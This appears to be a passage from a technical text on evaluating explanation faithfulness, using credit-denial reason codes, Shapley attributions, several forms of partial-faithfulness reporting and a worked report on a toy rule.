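Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in a credit denial notice, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their method starts from an approved reference profile, switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch raises the predicted risk. It then averages each factor's increase over every possible order of switching. This average is the factor's Shapley contribution, and the notice names the factors with the largest contributions.

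Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this ranking as a faithfulness specification, which leaves the order of the notices unchanged but makes two choices visible. One choice is the reference profile. Suppose that each percentage point of debt relative to income adds 0.05 to the risk score, and each year of credit history subtracts 0.2:

| Factor | Applicant | Barely approved profile | Contribution | Very strong profile | Contribution |
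|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt relative to income | 45% | 40% | 0.25 | 10% | 1.75 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 6 years | 0.80 | 8 years | 1.20 |

If a notice had room for only one reason, it would list credit history under the first comparison and debt under the second. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting supports a reference close to the approval boundary. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the applicant needs to know where it fell short. One of the official examples also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every factor.

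The other choice concerns factors that interact, and the setting does not determine this one. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley contribution | Drop in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
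|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley method splits the joint effect in half, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help more than correcting either named factor. Ranking by the last column fails when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, because correcting one alone changes nothing and so neither factor gets any credit.

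In the example, neither column identifies the most useful pair either. Correcting late payments and either history or credit use lowers the score by 7. Correcting late payments and inquiries lowers it by 5.5, and correcting history and credit use lowers it by only 4, because they share a single effect. Ranking the possible notices by the combined effect of correcting everything they name would find the most useful pair, but this assumes that the applicant can correct both factors.

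Shanklin and colleagues therefore ask anyone who uses the bank's ranking to explain why dividing up joint effects should decide which reasons an applicant sees, but they don't propose another ranking. They leave the choice of assessment rule and aggregation to future work, so they don't set a minimum score for notices. Their analysis does give a reason to reject some evaluations. For example, a high score against a very strong profile is poor evidence that a notice gives the right reasons for refusal.

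### Explanations that people can check by acting

A developer looking for a fault can use a much rougher explanation. Suppose a heat map suggests that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital's stamp. The developer can cover the stamp on a hundred images, run the classifier again and see whether its diagnoses change. If they don't, the developer has lost a few minutes and can test another possible cause.

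An applicant who acts on a wrong reason may spend a year building a credit history before finding out. The applicant usually can't rerun the lender's model and didn't choose the explanation method.

The difference is easy to express as a break-even point. Let G be what a person gains by acting on a correct explanation, L what the person loses by acting on a wrong one, and p the probability that the explanation is correct. Acting is worthwhile on average if

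p > L/(G + L)

If a correct lead saves the developer five hours and a wrong one wastes ten minutes, the probability p that the explanation is correct only has to exceed 10/310, or about 3%, for using it to help on average. If a wrong reason would hurt the applicant three times as much as a correct one would help, p has to exceed 75%.

The relevant p is the probability for the case at hand, which can differ a lot from the average, as it does for "y = C" when A and B are both yes. A lender also can't use the calculation to justify inaccuracy on the grounds that its own losses are small, since the error harms the applicant.

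Acting on an explanation tests only some of its claims. If covering the stamp changes the diagnoses, the stamp matters on those images, but the classifier may also rely on a scanner mark that the heat map missed. Covering the stamp could also change the output because the classifier has never seen a blank patch there. If an explanation wrongly shows no fault, the developer has nothing to act on. A rough explanation is therefore good enough for suggesting faults but not for declaring a model free of them.

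### Five ways to report partial faithfulness

Because uses differ so much, a single score can't serve all of them. Earlier sections introduced several alternatives, and each gives the reader something different. With all eight inputs equally likely, they describe "y = C" as follows:

| Form of report | Result for "y = C" | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | passes at 80%, fails at 90% | whether the explanation meets a stated standard |
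| Curve over complexity | 62.5%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 100% for the best rules with 0 to 3 variables | how much each added variable improves fidelity |
| Score with coverage | 100% on 75% of inputs | where to rely on the explanation |
| Tail statistic | mean error of 1 on the worst 5% of inputs | how bad the bad cases are |
| Certified region | no errors when "A and B" is false | where errors are impossible |

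All five can mislead, either because someone wants a flattering result or because a researcher makes convenient choices without noticing.

Researchers can easily game a threshold by choosing it after they see the score. A threshold also rewards explanations that barely pass. And a small change in the threshold can double the size of the circuit needed to meet it, as in Elimadi's comparison.

A curve avoids the need to choose a cutoff, but the result depends on how the evaluator counts complexity. For example, if a researcher defines D as "(A and B) or C", the rule "y = D" has one variable and is always right. A curve also looks better next to a weak competitor, such as an older method at its default settings.

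Reporting a score with its coverage protects readers who apply the explanation only inside the stated region. But an evaluator can inflate the score by choosing the region to fit the explanation's successes, or by choosing one where a constant answer would do just as well, such as the inputs where C is yes. A score on the region where "A and B" is false is better evidence, because "always yes" and "always no" are each right on only half of those inputs.

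A tail statistic depends on where the tail begins, so anyone free to choose the percentile can hide failures. The explanation "y = C" fails on 12.5% of inputs, so the 95th percentile of its error is 1, the maximum, while the 85th percentile is 0.

A certificate is the hardest of the five to fake, since a valid proof holds no matter who wrote it. But the author chooses what to prove, so the region may contain only one realistic input, the tolerance may be so loose that the claim hardly matters, or the certified circuit may include almost the whole network.

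Fixing the measure, threshold and region in advance prevents most of this, especially if someone else draws the test inputs. A trivial claim can still be certified, so readers have to judge from the claim itself whether it is trivial.

Different forms of reporting also suit different readers. An applicant needs to know whether the explanation covers their case, so coverage matters more to them than the average. Someone who expects an attacker needs a certificate, or at least a serious search for the worst case. A researcher comparing methods can learn more from a curve. A regulator who has to accept or reject a notice needs a threshold, but can ask for the other figures before choosing that threshold.

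### What a faithfulness report needs

Shanklin and colleagues ask evaluators to report their specification together with the reasons for it, so that others can judge whether it fits the use. For explanations more generally, a useful report has eight elements:

1. **The claim.** It should be precise enough to be false. "C is important" is too vague, while "the output is yes exactly when C is yes" can be tested. The claim should also make clear whether it concerns only the outputs or the steps inside the model as well.
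2. **The inputs tested.** Readers need to know where the inputs came from, how often each kind occurred and which ones the evaluator discarded.
3. **The comparisons.** These include any ablation or swap, the values that replaced the originals, and the distance or grade used. Such details can decide whether a circuit looks faithful.
4. **The aggregation.** An average needs a tail statistic or a worst case beside it.
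5. **A trivial baseline.** This might be a constant answer, a random circuit or equal weights on every word, scored in the same way.
6. **The complexity.** The report should name the unit and include any vocabulary that the reader has to learn.
7. **The uncertainty.** Sampling error belongs here, as does any change in the result when the evaluator makes another reasonable choice.
8. **Known failures.** A description of the inputs that fail is more useful than their number.

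Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest organising the last element with a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who sorted the properties of a scientific model into those known to match the real system, those known not to match, and those nobody has checked. An explanation's inputs fall into the same three groups. The third is easy to forget, but if a report leaves it out, readers may assume the explanation works for those inputs.

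### A report on "y = C"

Applied to the running example, the eight elements give this report:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model's output is yes exactly when C is yes. The claim concerns outputs only, not the steps inside the model. |
| Inputs tested | All eight combinations of A, B and C, with equal weight because nothing is known about how often each occurs. |
| Comparisons | The rule's output against the model's on the same input, with an error of 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. No ablations or swaps. |
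| Aggregation | Right on 87.5% of inputs on average. The worst-case error is 1. |
| Trivial baseline | "Always yes" is right on 62.5%. The rule removes two thirds of the baseline's errors. |
| Complexity | One variable. No rule with two variables does better, and the exact rule needs three. |
| Uncertainty | No sampling error, because the test covered every input. The result depends heavily on the input distribution. If A and B are each yes 90% of the time and C 10%, independently, the rule is right only 27% of the time and "always yes" 83%. |
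| Known failures | Wrong when A and B are yes and C is no. Exact when "A and B" is false, which covers 75% of inputs. |

The rule's score of 87.5% looks less impressive against the baseline, since it is 25 percentage points better than a constant answer. Where A and B are both yes, the rule does worse than the constant answer, because it is right on only one of the two inputs and the constant is right on both.

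For a large model, several entries would be less exact. An evaluator who tested 200 random inputs and found the rule right on 175 would report 87.5%, give or take about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The evaluator would also have to look for a pattern in the 25 failures and check any pattern on new inputs. Testing a claim about internal steps would require swaps, including enough where the explanation predicts that the output will change.

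Most people affected by a decision won't read such a table. They need to know the claim, whether it covers their case, and what it leaves out. For this model, one sentence is enough: "The answer is yes when C is yes, and otherwise no, unless A and B are both yes."

That sentence is now the exact rule rather than an idealisation, because it includes the only exception to "y = C". Listing every failure always makes an explanation exact, but it also removes some or all of the simplicity gained by leaving them out. For a real network the full list would usually be far too long, so the author has to choose which failures to mention. The applicant's own case should come first, followed by failures that affect many people or do serious harm.
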